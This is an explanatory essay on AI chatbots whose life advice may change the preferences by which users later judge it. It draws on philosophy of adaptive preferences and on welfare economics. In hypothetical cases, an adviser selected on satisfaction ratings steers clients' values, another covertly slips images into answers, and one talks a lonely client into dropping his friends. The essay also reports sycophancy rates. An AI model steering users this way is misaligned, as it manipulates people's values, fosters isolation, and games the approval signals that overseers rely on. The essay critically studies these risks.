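# Self-confirming AI life advice: when an adviser changes the preferences by which its advice is judged

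## What is self-confirming life advice?

Self-confirming life advice is advice on how to live that changes the standard by which its recipients judge their own lives, so that they come to approve of the advice whatever its merits. Parents, priests and career counsellors can all give it, but this report is about AI systems, chiefly chatbots, which millions of people now consult about jobs, partners and where to live. Philosophers have long studied a related phenomenon, adaptive preferences, which are wants that people form by adjusting to limited or imposed options. Machine-learning researchers study another, performative prediction, in which publishing or acting on a prediction changes the outcome predicted.

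In an invented case, Mira has been offered a promotion in the city but is also thinking of moving to a small town. She asks an AI adviser which to choose. Today she rates both prospects 6 out of 10. After a year in either life, she will rate the one she chose 8 and the other 5. Whichever the adviser recommends, Mira will follow the advice and be glad a year later that she did.

The adviser cannot learn from Mira's approval which life was better. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first, and Mira is certain to approve of whichever option she chooses, the promotion or the town, whether or not it was the better one. An adviser that tossed a coin for each of a thousand people like her would therefore satisfy all of them.

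This problem is harder than the usual one in judging advice. Someone who tests a drug cannot see how a treated patient would have fared without it, but a large enough trial makes up for that by comparing groups. If five hundred copies of Mira went to the city for the promotion and five hundred went to the town, both groups would report an average of 8, and each group would rate its own option three points above the other. Even with data on both choices, we would not know which was better.

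Mira's numbers can arise without either life changing. Suppose she cares, at one time or another, about three things: standing at work, quiet, and good company. She scores each life on all three, and her scores stay the same all year.

| | Standing | Quiet | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Small town | 3 | 9 | 7 |

Before she chooses, she gives half the weight to standing, half to quiet and none to company, so each life scores (9 + 3) / 2 = 6. A year into the promotion, she no longer minds the noise and has grown fond of her colleagues, so she gives half the weight to standing and half to company. The promotion now scores (9 + 7) / 2 = 8 and the town (3 + 7) / 2 = 5. If she had spent the year in the town instead, she would have stopped caring about standing. With half the weight on quiet and half on company, the town would score 8 and the promotion 5. Either choice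 changes her evaluative standard, the preferences and values by which a person judges how well their life is going.

### Four routes to approval

Clients who are satisfied with advice often have good reasons to be. The case in the table is one of four ways a client can come to approve of advice.

The adviser may have given Mira accurate information. For example, she believes the promotion would have her travelling every week, but the adviser reads the contract and tells her it means one trip a month. She raises her score for quiet in that life from 3 to 5. The promotion now scores 7 overall to the town's 6, so she takes it. By the standard she held before the conversation, she chose better than she would have alone.

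The advice could instead improve her circumstances. The adviser suggests that she accept the promotion only if she can work from home two days a week, and the firm agrees. The promotion again scores 7, this time because the job itself has become quieter.

Advice can also change Mira's factual beliefs without making them more accurate. If the adviser wrongly convinces her that the town's one large employer is about to close, she will be relieved to have stayed in the city. Her approval rests on a mistake, though she could correct it by reading a local newspaper.

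A newspaper could not do the same for the Mira in the table, because her evaluative standard has changed. She is right about the contract, the town and her own diary. She approves because of a preference shift, which is a change in what she wants or values rather than in her beliefs or circumstances. In this report, advice is self-confirming only if it produces approval through a preference shift.

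The adviser may change Mira's preferences directly, through weeks of conversation about the pleasures of a slow life that lead her to prize quiet. Or it may say a single sentence, and her experiences over the following year change her preferences. Either way, the recommendation sets off the change that later vindicates it. The second case also shows why we need a no-advice baseline, meaning how Mira's life and preferences would have developed without the adviser. If she had decided by tossing a coin herself, the year would have changed her just as much without any adviser.

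In practice the routes are hard to separate. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger 2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's account of transformative experience. On this account, a new kind of life can teach a person what that life is like, which they mostly could not have learned any other way, and it can also change what they value. In the standard example, a new parent finds out what having a child is like and may also come to prefer staying at home to going out. Mira's 8 for the town is a case of correct information if she discovered what small towns are like, and of a changed standard if living there changed what she values. One could tell which by giving the earlier Mira everything the later Mira knows and asking whether she too says 8. On Paul's account nobody can run that test for an unfamiliar kind of life, because the knowledge comes only from living it.

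A changed standard is also not necessarily a worse one. Mira gave no weight to company before she chose, and many people would say that she was wrong and has since learned better. They may be right, but her later approval is poor evidence of it, because she would approve just as warmly of a change for the worse.

### Why nobody has to intend it

Advice can become self-confirming without a manipulator behind it. Villiger takes up the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's point that a system that predicts preferences can become more accurate either by anticipating people's tastes better or by changing their tastes to fit its predictions. He imagines a viewer who moderately enjoys a film that Netflix recommended and pauses it several times. The software could revise its estimate of her taste, or it could keep offering similar films. She is busy, and searching the whole catalogue would take more time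 than it saved, so she keeps watching what comes up. People tend to grow fonder of what they see repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect, and in time she likes the films, so the prediction becomes correct. Villiger offers this as a possibility, supported by the exposure effect, and does not present evidence that Netflix works this way.

The same thing could happen to an adviser on larger matters. Suppose a developer asks clients a year later how satisfied they are and keeps whichever version of the adviser earns the highest ratings. Some lives change people more than others. Suppose Mira could also choose a third life, which she rates 4 today but would rate 9 after a year in it. A version that recommends that life will earn higher ratings than versions that recommend the promotion or the town, and the developer will keep it, perhaps without learning why its clients are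 content. Steering means scoring well by changing the people advised rather than by learning about them. Selection on ratings can favour steering even when the developer, the client and the survey's designers all mean well.

### How it differs from flattery

Language model researchers have paid far more attention to flattery, which they call sycophancy, than to self-confirming advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes sycophancy as agreeing excessively with a person's perspective instead of challenging it. A flatterer leaves Mira's wants unchanged and praises whichever option she already leans towards, the town or the promotion. A self-confirming adviser may instead tell her to take the promotion when she longs for the town, hold firm when she objects, and earn her gratitude a year later, once her wants have changed.

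So a check for flattery can miss self-confirming advice. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people had asked its Claude models for guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, with higher rates in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). The rate was 18% when users pushed back, double the rate when they did not. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The adviser that talks Mira out of the town would meet all four criteria.

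Flattery can also be measured against human judgment in a way that the advice to Mira cannot. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which Stanford researchers gave AI systems descriptions of antisocial behaviour, such as a boss making advances to a subordinate or someone deliberately littering in a park. The systems told people that they were in the right 49% more often than humans did. The comparison is meaningful because most onlookers agree that the boss is in the wrong, whereas a panel of sensible people would be divided over whether Mira should choose the promotion or the town, as she was.

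### What Mira's 8 is worth

Whether the advice did Mira good depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. They usually sort theories of well-being into three families, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasant experience and the absence of suffering. For them, Mira's 8 matters as a report of how her days feel. If she enjoys them more than she would have enjoyed the days of the other life, she is better off, even though her values changed along the way. But her rating may also reflect what she now values. She may say 8 because she prizes status and has plenty of it, even though she sleeps badly and dreads Mondays. A hedonist would then judge her well-being by how she feels rather than by her rating.

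On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. These theories give the most weight to Mira's 8, so they are the most vulnerable to self-confirming advice, because the gap between a life and a person's wants can be closed by changing either one. Their defenders disagree about which wants count. Both lives still score 6 by the wants Mira had when she asked, but hers scores 8 by the wants she has now. Some defenders count only what a person would want if fully informed. This resolves the case of the false rumour about the town's employer, but it does not obviously resolve the case in the table, where Mira has her facts right both before and after the year.

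Objective-list theories hold that certain things, commonly including friendship, knowledge, achievement and health, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, Mira's 8 is evidence of how good her life is, but it could be wrong. A theorist who listed standing, quiet and company with equal weight would score each life at 19/3, a little over 6, at both the start and the end of the year. The year would then have changed Mira's opinion of her life but not its value. The difficulty is that somebody has to write the list and set the weights, and Mira has to live with the result.

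### How many people ask

People now routinely ask chatbots questions like Mira's. Anthropic's researchers sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they personally should do ("Should I…?"). The most common topics in that group were health and wellness (27%) and careers (26%). The share on ChatGPT may be larger. According to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), an OpenAI employee gave The New York Times an internal document that puts requests for life advice at about 15% of conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI did not release the document. The two companies have different users and may define "advice" differently, so the gap between 6% and 15% is weak evidence of which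 chatbot people trust more.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The 68% refers to advice in general, so the share who have asked how to live may well be lower.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports on a survey of American adults that the centre ran in May. The centre classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", a broad category that includes people who chat with AI for amusement. Of these, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 39% had used it to think about their career or education. That is about one in seven adult internet users seeking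 advice on difficult situations with others, and one in ten using AI to think about career or education.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts in which people treat a language model as an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions. In 68,000 prompts from two public collections, such use rose between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. They also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 volunteers had donated from their own histories. Many of the volunteers had not realised how they were using AI, and said they were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. The researchers' categories range from handing over decisions to handing over normative judgements. The latter bear most directly on self-confirming advice, because a person who asks a chatbot what ought to matter to them is asking for part of the standard by which they will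 later judge its answer.

Most of the evidence on whether this advice is good comes from users' approval of it. In the Elon survey, 71% of companion users said that AI gives them good advice, although 35% also said that it sometimes agrees with them too much. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026) reports on a poll published in October by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. More than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. Mira would have given the same answers after a year in either life. Transcripts don't settle the question either, since according to Anthropic's researchers they cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

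## What is an adaptive preference, and why distrust satisfaction that rests on one?

Philosophers were arguing about approval like Mira's decades before anyone could ask a chatbot, and their standard example is a fox. In Aesop's fable, which La Fontaine retold in verse, a hungry fox sees ripe grapes on a high vine, cannot reach them and remarks that they are sour anyway. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, took the fox as his model for what he called adaptive preferences, where the constraints on a choice shape the wants behind it. Someone with an adaptive preference wants what they want because they believe that the alternatives are out of reach, and not because of anything they have noticed about the options themselves. (The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, uses the same term for status-quo-favouring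 preferences, with which people still prefer a thing after obtaining it if they preferred it before.)

The fable fits the idea only loosely. Whether grapes are sour is a matter of fact, so a fox who calls sweet grapes sour is mistaken, like the Mira who believed the rumour about the town's employer. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, points out that the fox might instead have stopped wanting the grapes. The fox would then have everything he wanted without having made a mistake. This harder case is the one that resembles Mira's.

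### Elster's argument

Elster's target was the utilitarian view that we should judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. In the book's title chapter, *Sour grapes* (2016 edition), he asks why satisfaction should be the test when wants "may be shaped by a process that preempts the choice". His argument has three steps:

1. The fox thinks the grapes are sour, so by his own preferences he loses nothing if someone keeps them from him.
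2. He thinks they are sour only because he was already convinced that he could not have them.
3. His preference is therefore a result of the exclusion, and nobody can use it to justify the exclusion.

The same steps apply to advice. A year into the promotion, Mira prefers it to the town, but she prefers it because she took it. Her adviser therefore cannot use that preference to justify having recommended the promotion.

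Holton finds two complaints in Elster's argument. First, if people's wants adapted to everything, a rule to satisfy them would give no guidance, because whatever we did would satisfy them. The adviser who tosses a coin for a thousand clients is in this position. Second, Elster thinks that satisfying an adapted want is not good enough. The fox makes the best of things, but he would have done better with the grapes. This second complaint is harder to make on Mira's behalf, since neither of her two lives is plainly better than the other.

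Elster objected to only some adjustments of wants to circumstances. Someone who knows that a thing is out of reach can deliberately try to want it less, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend, and Elster calls this character planning. Suppose Mira's mother falls ill and needs her in the city. Mira wants to stop pining for the town, so she joins a choir and gives up reading property listings, and by spring she has stopped. The fox ends up in much the same state, but he did nothing to bring it about and does not know that it happened. Elster also thought that character planning has limits. Some states of mind, such as spontaneity, cannot be reached by aiming at them, and in his preface he calls it hubris to think one can be master of one's soul.

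### Satisfied people in bad conditions

The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring welfare by asking people how they are doing. One of his examples, in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal, and Sen concluded that they had learned to expect little and seldom complain. An official who assigned doctors based on these complaints would have favored the widowers.

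Strictly speaking, the widows were describing their health, not what they wanted. A widow who called her health good might not have known she was ill, which would be a factual mistake. Or she might have known exactly how she felt and considered it good enough for someone like her, in which case her answer reflects her standard. We can't tell from the survey how often each happened.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a similar mixture in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met women outside Mahabubnagar, in southern India, who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation, and had not thought of themselves as malnourished, until they talked about it with people from a government programme. Afterwards they were far less content, and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

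In this case, advice changed what people expected of their lives, and their satisfaction fell. Few would say the programme harmed them, although it would have counted as a failure in a client satisfaction survey.

Sen and Nussbaum both conclude that we should judge how people are doing by their capabilities, what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. Nussbaum has listed the central capabilities, while Sen has declined to fix a list. Looking at capabilities lets us check the widows' answers independently, because a doctor can examine them. But Mira will have enough to eat in either life, and no examination would reveal whether she ought to care more about standing or about quiet. The capability approach gives us a reason to doubt her 8, but we can't use it to work out a better number.

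### Was the preference formed in the wrong way?

One reason to discount an adapted preference is that the person did not form it freely. Elster says that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy. But Colburn objects in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) that Elster never defines autonomy. Elster treats it as whatever remains once we set aside the suspect ways of forming preferences, so we would already need to know why adaptation is suspect before we could say that it undermines autonomy.

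Colburn tries three repairs, using Elster's remarks about how the fox differs from someone who plans their character. The first is that the fox's change is purely causal, as Elster sometimes says, but deliberate planning presumably has causes too. The second is that the fox's change is unconscious. But then hunger and sleepiness would threaten our autonomy every day, since hardly anyone brings them on deliberately.

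Elster's remaining suggestion is that planners shape their wants by a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have, whereas a mere drive shapes the fox's. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she could get rid of this disobedient feeling. If she succeeds, it is hard to believe she has become more autonomous. Her wish may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

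On Colburn's account, people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. They are not deciding for themselves if the influence on them is covert, meaning that it explains their preference only as long as they do not know about it.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film and the audience wants ice cream at the interval. A woman in the queue explains her craving by praising the raspberry ripple. If she thought the hidden frames were her only reason for wanting it, she could not go on wanting it in the same way. Similarly, the fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour while admitting that his only reason for believing it is that he can't reach them.

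Mira's situation differs from the fox's because both lives were open to her when she asked. She was adjusting to a recommendation rather than to a lack of options. By the following year somebody else had bought the house in the town, so she may also have adapted to its being unavailable, although she gave it up herself.

We can't tell from the pattern of Mira's ratings which kind of change she underwent. Elster observed that people like the fox tend to downgrade what they cannot have, while planners tend to upgrade what they can. Over the year, Mira's rating of the promotion rose by more than her rating of the town fell, which makes her look more like a planner, even though she didn't plan any of it. Colburn treats these tendencies as descriptions and distinguishes the two kinds of change by whether the influence was covert.

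On that test, it matters how the adviser changed her. Suppose it argues for the pleasures of a slow life over several weeks and convinces her. She can tell a friend exactly what persuaded her and remain persuaded, so the influence isn't covert. Suppose instead that it slips pictures of village greens into its answers about tax and recipes, and she warms to small towns just from seeing them. She will explain her new taste by saying that small towns are quiet. This influence is covert even if every picture was accurate, because if she found out about the pictures, she would have to find a better reason for her taste or else distrust it.

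Suppose instead that the adviser says only "Take the promotion" and does nothing more to influence Mira over the following year. She can fully explain how her preferences changed. She is fond of her colleagues because she sees them every day, and she would have grown just as fond of her neighbours in the town. Recognising this does not make her any less fond of her colleagues. By Colburn's standard she has decided for herself what is valuable, but her approval is still as useless for judging the advice as it was before. The objection about autonomy therefore applies to manipulative advisers but not to self-confirming advice that works openly.

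Colburn also mentions someone who has failed at character planning and turns to an expert in covert preference change. Because this person knowingly decides to undergo the covert techniques, they could still be planning their own character. Similarly, in the version where Mira has to stay in the city, she could ask a chatbot to help her stop wanting the town, and might not care how it did so. In the original case, though, she only asked which life to choose and never agreed to a change in what she cares about.

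### Bruckner's defence

In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences that people acquire in this way. His earlier, more general defence of adaptive preferences starts from the idea that what people prefer ordinarily gives them some reason to act. People's preferences respond to their past choices all the time, and we do not usually think the preferences irrational because of it. He concludes that we should presume an adapted preference is also rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if they have not actually reflected.

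Bruckner argues against Colburn by distinguishing the causes of a preference from its justification, and what first produced it from what sustains it now. The woman in the cinema might learn about the hidden frames, reflect that the evening is warm and that she likes raspberry ripple, and buy the ice cream anyway. Colburn allows for this reaction, but Bruckner suspects that Colburn's discussion of it conflates causes with justifications. Still, the exchange has led Bruckner to ask that people reflect on how they came by a preference as well as on what they prefer.

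This test would catch some bad advice. Someone might well disown her taste for small towns if she learned that it came from pictures among the recipes. But the Mira who took the promotion passes easily, because she approves of caring about company and of having learned to care about it by having some. She would also have passed if she had gone to the town, because in each life she reflects with the values that the year has given her. The same problem arises with Friedman's obedient wife, who judges her feelings by a wish that her upbringing gave her.

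Bruckner's defence holds only for how Mira should act now. She has good reason to keep a job she has come to like, and it would be perverse to resign for the sake of a love of quiet she no longer feels. But her endorsement of the job does not settle whether the adviser was right to recommend it.

People who reflect on their reasons may also fail to notice that the meaning of those reasons has changed. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptive preferences involve this error, in which people change the content of the reasons behind the new preference. Mira, for example, may have said all along that she wants work that matters. Before the promotion she meant work that helps particular people, and now she means work with a large budget. She will sincerely report that her reasons haven't changed. To catch the change, someone would have had to ask her at the start what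 she meant by work that matters, and keep the answer.

### Is it a preference for the wrong thing?

The philosopher Serene Khader locates the fault in what people come to want. Her book on the subject appeared in 2011, and Ann Cudd reviewed it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. On Khader's definition, an adaptive preference meets three conditions:

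1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. We believe that the person might be persuaded to change it by examining it and by experiencing better conditions.

Khader keeps her idea of flourishing vague on purpose. She wants aid workers to settle the details by deliberating with the people they hope to help.

Khader rejects the complaint about autonomy, partly because people in bad conditions often choose sensibly among poor options. One of her examples is a woman who risks catching HIV from her husband rather than anger him. If refusing him would mean losing his income and her physical safety, the woman may have weighed the dangers and accepted the risk that seemed smaller. An observer might think she is too meek to stand up for herself, but Khader warns outsiders against mistaking such a trade-off for an adaptive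 preference.

She gives a related warning about inferring people's preferences from their choices, which also applies to AI advisers. Suppose a mother works nights because only that shift leaves her free to look after her children. A system that learned from her choices might infer that she likes working nights and recommend more night shifts.

Cudd doubts that autonomy is irrelevant. She thinks Khader infers what these preferences are from premises about how we should treat people. It may be wrong to tell a woman to abandon the values of her culture, but it does not follow that she holds them autonomously. Cudd also notes that Khader allows that some people act rationally on adaptive preferences. She asks why, if nothing is wrong with the preferences, we shouldn't just say that these people are choosing under bad conditions.

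Khader's definition does not help us judge the advice to Mira, who could flourish in the city or in the town, but it is more useful for another invented client, Tomas. He is lonely after a divorce, and his AI adviser suggests that he spend his evenings talking to it instead of ringing his old friends. A year later he has no friends, wants none and calls himself content. His preference plausibly meets all three of Khader's conditions, since most people would count friendship as part of basic flourishing, he came to his view in isolation, and a few good evenings in company might change his mind. This would be true however openly the adviser had argued its case. Khader's account can therefore identify bad advice that would pass Colburn's test.

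The second condition fits advice awkwardly. If Tomas had a full social life until the adviser talked him out of it, he would have formed his preference in good conditions, and the definition would not count it as adaptive. Yet his contentment seems no more trustworthy for that. When a preference comes from advice, the reason to distrust it lies mainly in the first condition, and somebody has to decide what that condition covers. Khader herself warns against confusing difference with deprivation, and Tomas may have discovered that he is happy living with little company.

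### Does adaptation itself matter?

If Tomas's contentment is equally doubtful whether or not his preference counts as adaptive, then perhaps adaptation was never the problem. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, defends a general version of this thought. He takes no stand on whether the usual examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Some invented cases illustrate how one could reach that conclusion:

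1. A violinist injures her hand, can no longer play, and comes to love conducting. Her wants have adapted to a loss of options, but few people would see anything wrong with them. Adaptation is therefore not enough to make a preference suspect.
2. Two women say they are content in violent marriages. One had no means of leaving. The other had savings and a sister with a spare room, but a preacher convinced her that suffering is noble. Both women's contentment seems doubtful, so a preference can be suspect without any lack of options.
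3. Where we do distrust a preference, then, something else must explain why, such as harm, manipulation or ignorance. A theory of well-being or justice that takes account of those things has no further use for adaptation.

A defender of Elster could answer that each woman's contentment is doubtful for a different reason, and that in the first marriage the reason is adaptation. This is hard to maintain because the violinist's wants adapted too. The defender has to say how she differs from the wife, and the obvious answer is the violence.

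Dorsey's conclusion concerns what makes a preference a poor basis for someone's welfare or for justice. A preference can be a good basis for both and still be poor evidence that the events behind it were good for the person. Conducting may be very good for the violinist, but if she would have come to love whatever she could still do, her love of it does not show that the injury was a blessing. A lack of options can produce approval that would have followed either way, and so can a year among likeable colleagues or a persuasive adviser. We can therefore accept everything Dorsey says and still not count Mira's 8 in her adviser's favour.

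The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo thinks that adapted preferences can be good or bad for a person depending on whether we ask before or after the person has changed. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), she starts from L. A. Paul's idea of transformative experiences. What is good for people depends partly on what they care about, so once such an experience has changed them, the life they have adapted to may be better for them than the alternatives. Before the change, they can still have reason to object to becoming someone who wants that life.

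Suppose the third life open to Mira, which she rates 4 today but would rate 9 after a year in it, is a job so absorbing that she would drop her friends and not miss them. On Terlazzo's view, we should take the 9 seriously because by then the job would be good for her and losing it would harm her. We should also take the 4 seriously, because the prospect of not missing her friends is a reason for her to refuse the job now.

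An objective-list theorist would object that friendship does not become less valuable to Mira when she loses interest in it. Someone who accepts Terlazzo's argument still has to decide whether an adviser should serve the preferences Mira has when she asks or the ones she will have when she lives with the answer. But the argument explains why a friend could have good reason to warn Mira against the job today and no good reason to talk her out of it a year from now.

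## Can improvement be measured when the standard changes with the situation?

Economists face Mira's problem on a larger scale. Welfare economics, the study of which policies leave people better off, judges a policy by the preferences of the people it affects. A new railway is good to the extent that it gives them more of what they prefer. Von Weizsäcker calls this normative individualism, and it is attractive because no official has to decide for everyone else whether opera is worth more than football. But if living with the railway changes what people want, the standard is no longer independent of the railway it is used to judge. He compares it to a measuring rod whose length depends on the length of the table.

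He thinks economists have clung to the assumption that preferences are fixed because they saw no other way to keep people's own preferences as the standard. George Stigler and Gary Becker went furthest in 1977, when they proposed that everybody has the same tastes and that economists should explain differences in behavior in other ways.

Von Weizsäcker's solution is to study how situations change preferences. A carpenter whose ruler stretches in warm weather can still measure a table if she knows how much it stretches per degree. With similar knowledge about preferences, we might still be able to use them to compare situations.

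### Preferences that favour the status quo

Suppose a person stays in situation x until her tastes settle. Von Weizsäcker calls the tastes she ends up with the preferences "induced" by x. More plainly, they are the preferences of someone used to x. In the simplest version of his model, tastes settle within one period, so what a person wants today depends only on what she had yesterday. He then assumes the following law:

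*If someone used to x prefers y to x, then someone used to y also prefers y to x.*

His example is a Berliner who would rather live in Paris. Once she has moved and got used to Paris, she still prefers it to Berlin. Fixed preferences also satisfy the law, so the traditional theory is a special case of his.

The preferences that obey this law are the ones that favour the status quo. Von Weizsäcker calls them "adaptive". Unlike Elster, he uses the word for a general tendency to value what one has, whether or not anything else was available, and he thinks this tendency makes people better off.

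Von Weizsäcker (2012) gives some evidence for it in a lecture, *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*. In an experiment he describes, a teacher gives coffee mugs to half of a class of 100 students and lets them trade. The owners put a substantially higher price on a mug than the other students do. Von Weizsäcker also says that British, German and Swiss people all complain about their health systems, but that large majorities in each country would vote to keep their own rather than either of the others.

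The law works in only one direction. If the Berliner wants to move to Paris, she will be glad afterwards that she did, but being glad afterwards doesn't imply that she wanted to move. Von Weizsäcker notes that the Prussian kings went to great trouble to make their subjects eat potatoes, and that once they had succeeded, the subjects preferred potatoes to other staples.

So among people with such preferences, satisfaction after following advice is weak evidence that the advice was good, but dissatisfaction is much stronger evidence that it was bad. Suppose the woman has settled in Paris and still prefers Berlin. By the law, if she had preferred Paris when she was used to Berlin, she would prefer it now. Whoever advised her to move therefore recommended something she did not want by either standard.

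### Small approved steps

The law does not determine whether A or B is better when people used to A prefer A and people used to B prefer B, as Mira would after a year in either of her lives. Von Weizsäcker does not conclude that everyone should stay where they are, because economists have always hoped to find improvements. He asks whether a person could get from A to B in small steps, each of which she approves of at the time, as her tastes change along the way, and whether she could get back from B to A in the same manner. If she could get to B but not back, he proposes that we regard B as better.

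We can see how this might happen by adding numbers to his two-good example. Ines goes to 2 concerts and on 8 hikes a year, and she minds losing whatever she is used to. To judge a new mix, she divides her usual number of concerts by the new number, does the same for hikes, and adds the results. Her usual mix always scores 1 + 1 = 2, and she accepts a change only if the new mix scores lower.

| Ines is used to | She considers | Score | Her answer |
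|---|---|---|---|
| 2 concerts, 8 hikes | 9 concerts, 4 hikes | 2/9 + 8/4 = 2.22 | No |
| 2 concerts, 8 hikes | 4 concerts, 6 hikes | 2/4 + 8/6 = 1.83 | Yes |
| 4 concerts, 6 hikes | 9 concerts, 4 hikes | 4/9 + 6/4 = 1.94 | Yes |
| 9 concerts, 4 hikes | 2 concerts, 8 hikes | 9/2 + 4/8 = 5 | No |

She refuses to go straight to 9 concerts and 4 hikes, but she gets there willingly in two steps.

Every change Ines accepts increases the number of concerts multiplied by the number of hikes, so no series of such changes can take her back to where she started. (If two positive numbers add up to less than 2, their product is less than 1. The product of her two fractions is the old product divided by the new one, so the new one must be larger.) Along her route, the product rises from 16 to 24 to 36. Von Weizsäcker calls a number of this kind a quasi-utility. It ranks every mix the same way whatever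 Ines is used to, even though her preferences change with what she is used to.

A series like hers is an improvement sequence, in which a person who is used to each situation prefers the next. To conclude that the last situation is better than the first, von Weizsäcker needs one more premise, the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people prefer an improvement sequence to staying put, provided they expect that such sequences never bring them back to where they began. They know their tastes will change along the way, although they may not know how. He considers the axiom a weak assumption that everyday life supports.

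### Why the steps do not go in a circle

With some preferences, a person could approve of every step in a series and still end up where he started. In his lecture, von Weizsäcker imagines that he values things less when he has them. He sells his piano for €500, finds that he now values a piano at €700, and buys it back at that price. Then somebody gives him €200. He approved of all three steps, but he is back where he began, and someone else has the €200 he lost on the piano. He argues that people with such preferences would be easy to exploit, so they would learn to behave differently or, over many generations, leave fewer descendants.

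His main theorem is that, under certain conditions, such circles cannot occur when preferences favour the status quo. The general proof is long, but he gives a short one for cases where a single scale can measure a person's satisfaction even as her tastes change. In this proof, U(x | y) is how satisfied someone used to y would be with x. He assumes that people are most satisfied with a situation when they are used to it, so U(x | x) is at least as large as U(x | y) for any y.

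1. Take an improvement sequence that starts at x₀ and goes on to x₁. Someone used to x₀ prefers x₁, so U(x₀ | x₀) < U(x₁ | x₀).
2. Getting used to x₁ cannot make her less satisfied with it, so U(x₁ | x₀) ≤ U(x₁ | x₁).
3. Together these give U(x₀ | x₀) < U(x₁ | x₁). The same reasoning applies to every later step, so satisfaction is higher at the end of the sequence than it was at the start.
4. The last situation therefore cannot be the first one again.

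If Mira's ratings were on such a scale, no series of approved steps could lead from the promotion to the town or back, because she rates each life 8 once she is used to it. Approved steps could lead from either one to the third life, which she would come to rate 9, but not back. In this special case, von Weizsäcker's ranking can never contradict a survey of how satisfied people are with the lives they have settled into. Anyone who distrusts the survey because the year changed Mira's standard has the same reason to distrust the ranking.

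Without a single scale of satisfaction, he needs three conditions:

- **Continuity.** If a person prefers y to x, she still does after a small enough change in x, in y or in her tastes.
- **Non-satiation.** More of everything is always better.
- **Regularity.** Economists draw an indifference curve through all the mixes of two goods that a person likes equally. If her tastes change, the new curve through a given mix must either coincide with the old one or meet it only at that mix. With more than two goods, he also assumes that if she can go from x to z by way of y, she can go by way of some blend of x and z.

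Von Weizsäcker also proves a converse. He assumes that people who face the same prices for long enough end up buying the same things, whatever they were used to at first. If there are then no circular sequences, a quasi-utility exists and preferences must favour the status quo. He therefore presents the absence of circular sequences and a preference for the status quo as equivalent in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014).

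### A circle of three lives

He uses his own example to show that the conditions are essential. In it, a person's preferences among three options depend on which one she is used to.

| Used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

These preferences satisfy the law. Someone used to A prefers B to A, and so does someone used to B. Likewise, people used to B or C prefer C to B, and people used to C or A prefer A to C. But a person who starts at A will gladly move to B, then to C, and then back to A.

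Suppose A is a job in the city, B is a café in a small town and C is a post abroad. If an adviser recommended the next move every few years, the client would agree with each recommendation in advance and be glad of it afterwards. After three moves, she would be back in the city, having paid for the moves and gained nothing from them. So her approval before and after every step does not guarantee that the series has done any good.

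The short proof fails here because no single scale fits the table. Satisfaction would have to rise with each move, so she would have to be more satisfied with A on returning to it than she could ever be once used to it. The three conditions exclude the table in another way, by requiring a continuous range of options between A, B and C. In an earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) says that his proof depends on continuity and that he cannot simply carry the theorem over to goods that come in whole numbers.

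Marriage and emigration look more like the table than like litres of milk. Marriage can't be divided into fractions, and "more of everything" has no clear meaning when the options are countries or spouses. Even Ines's case changes if hikes come only in whole numbers. She will never go from two hikes a year to one, because that change alone adds 2/1 = 2 to the score, however many concerts she gets in return. If a half-day walk counted as half a hike, she could make the change in two steps, given enough concerts. With whole hikes, the quasi-utility ranks 100 concerts and 1 hike above 29 concerts and 2 hikes, but no approved route leads from the second combination to the first.

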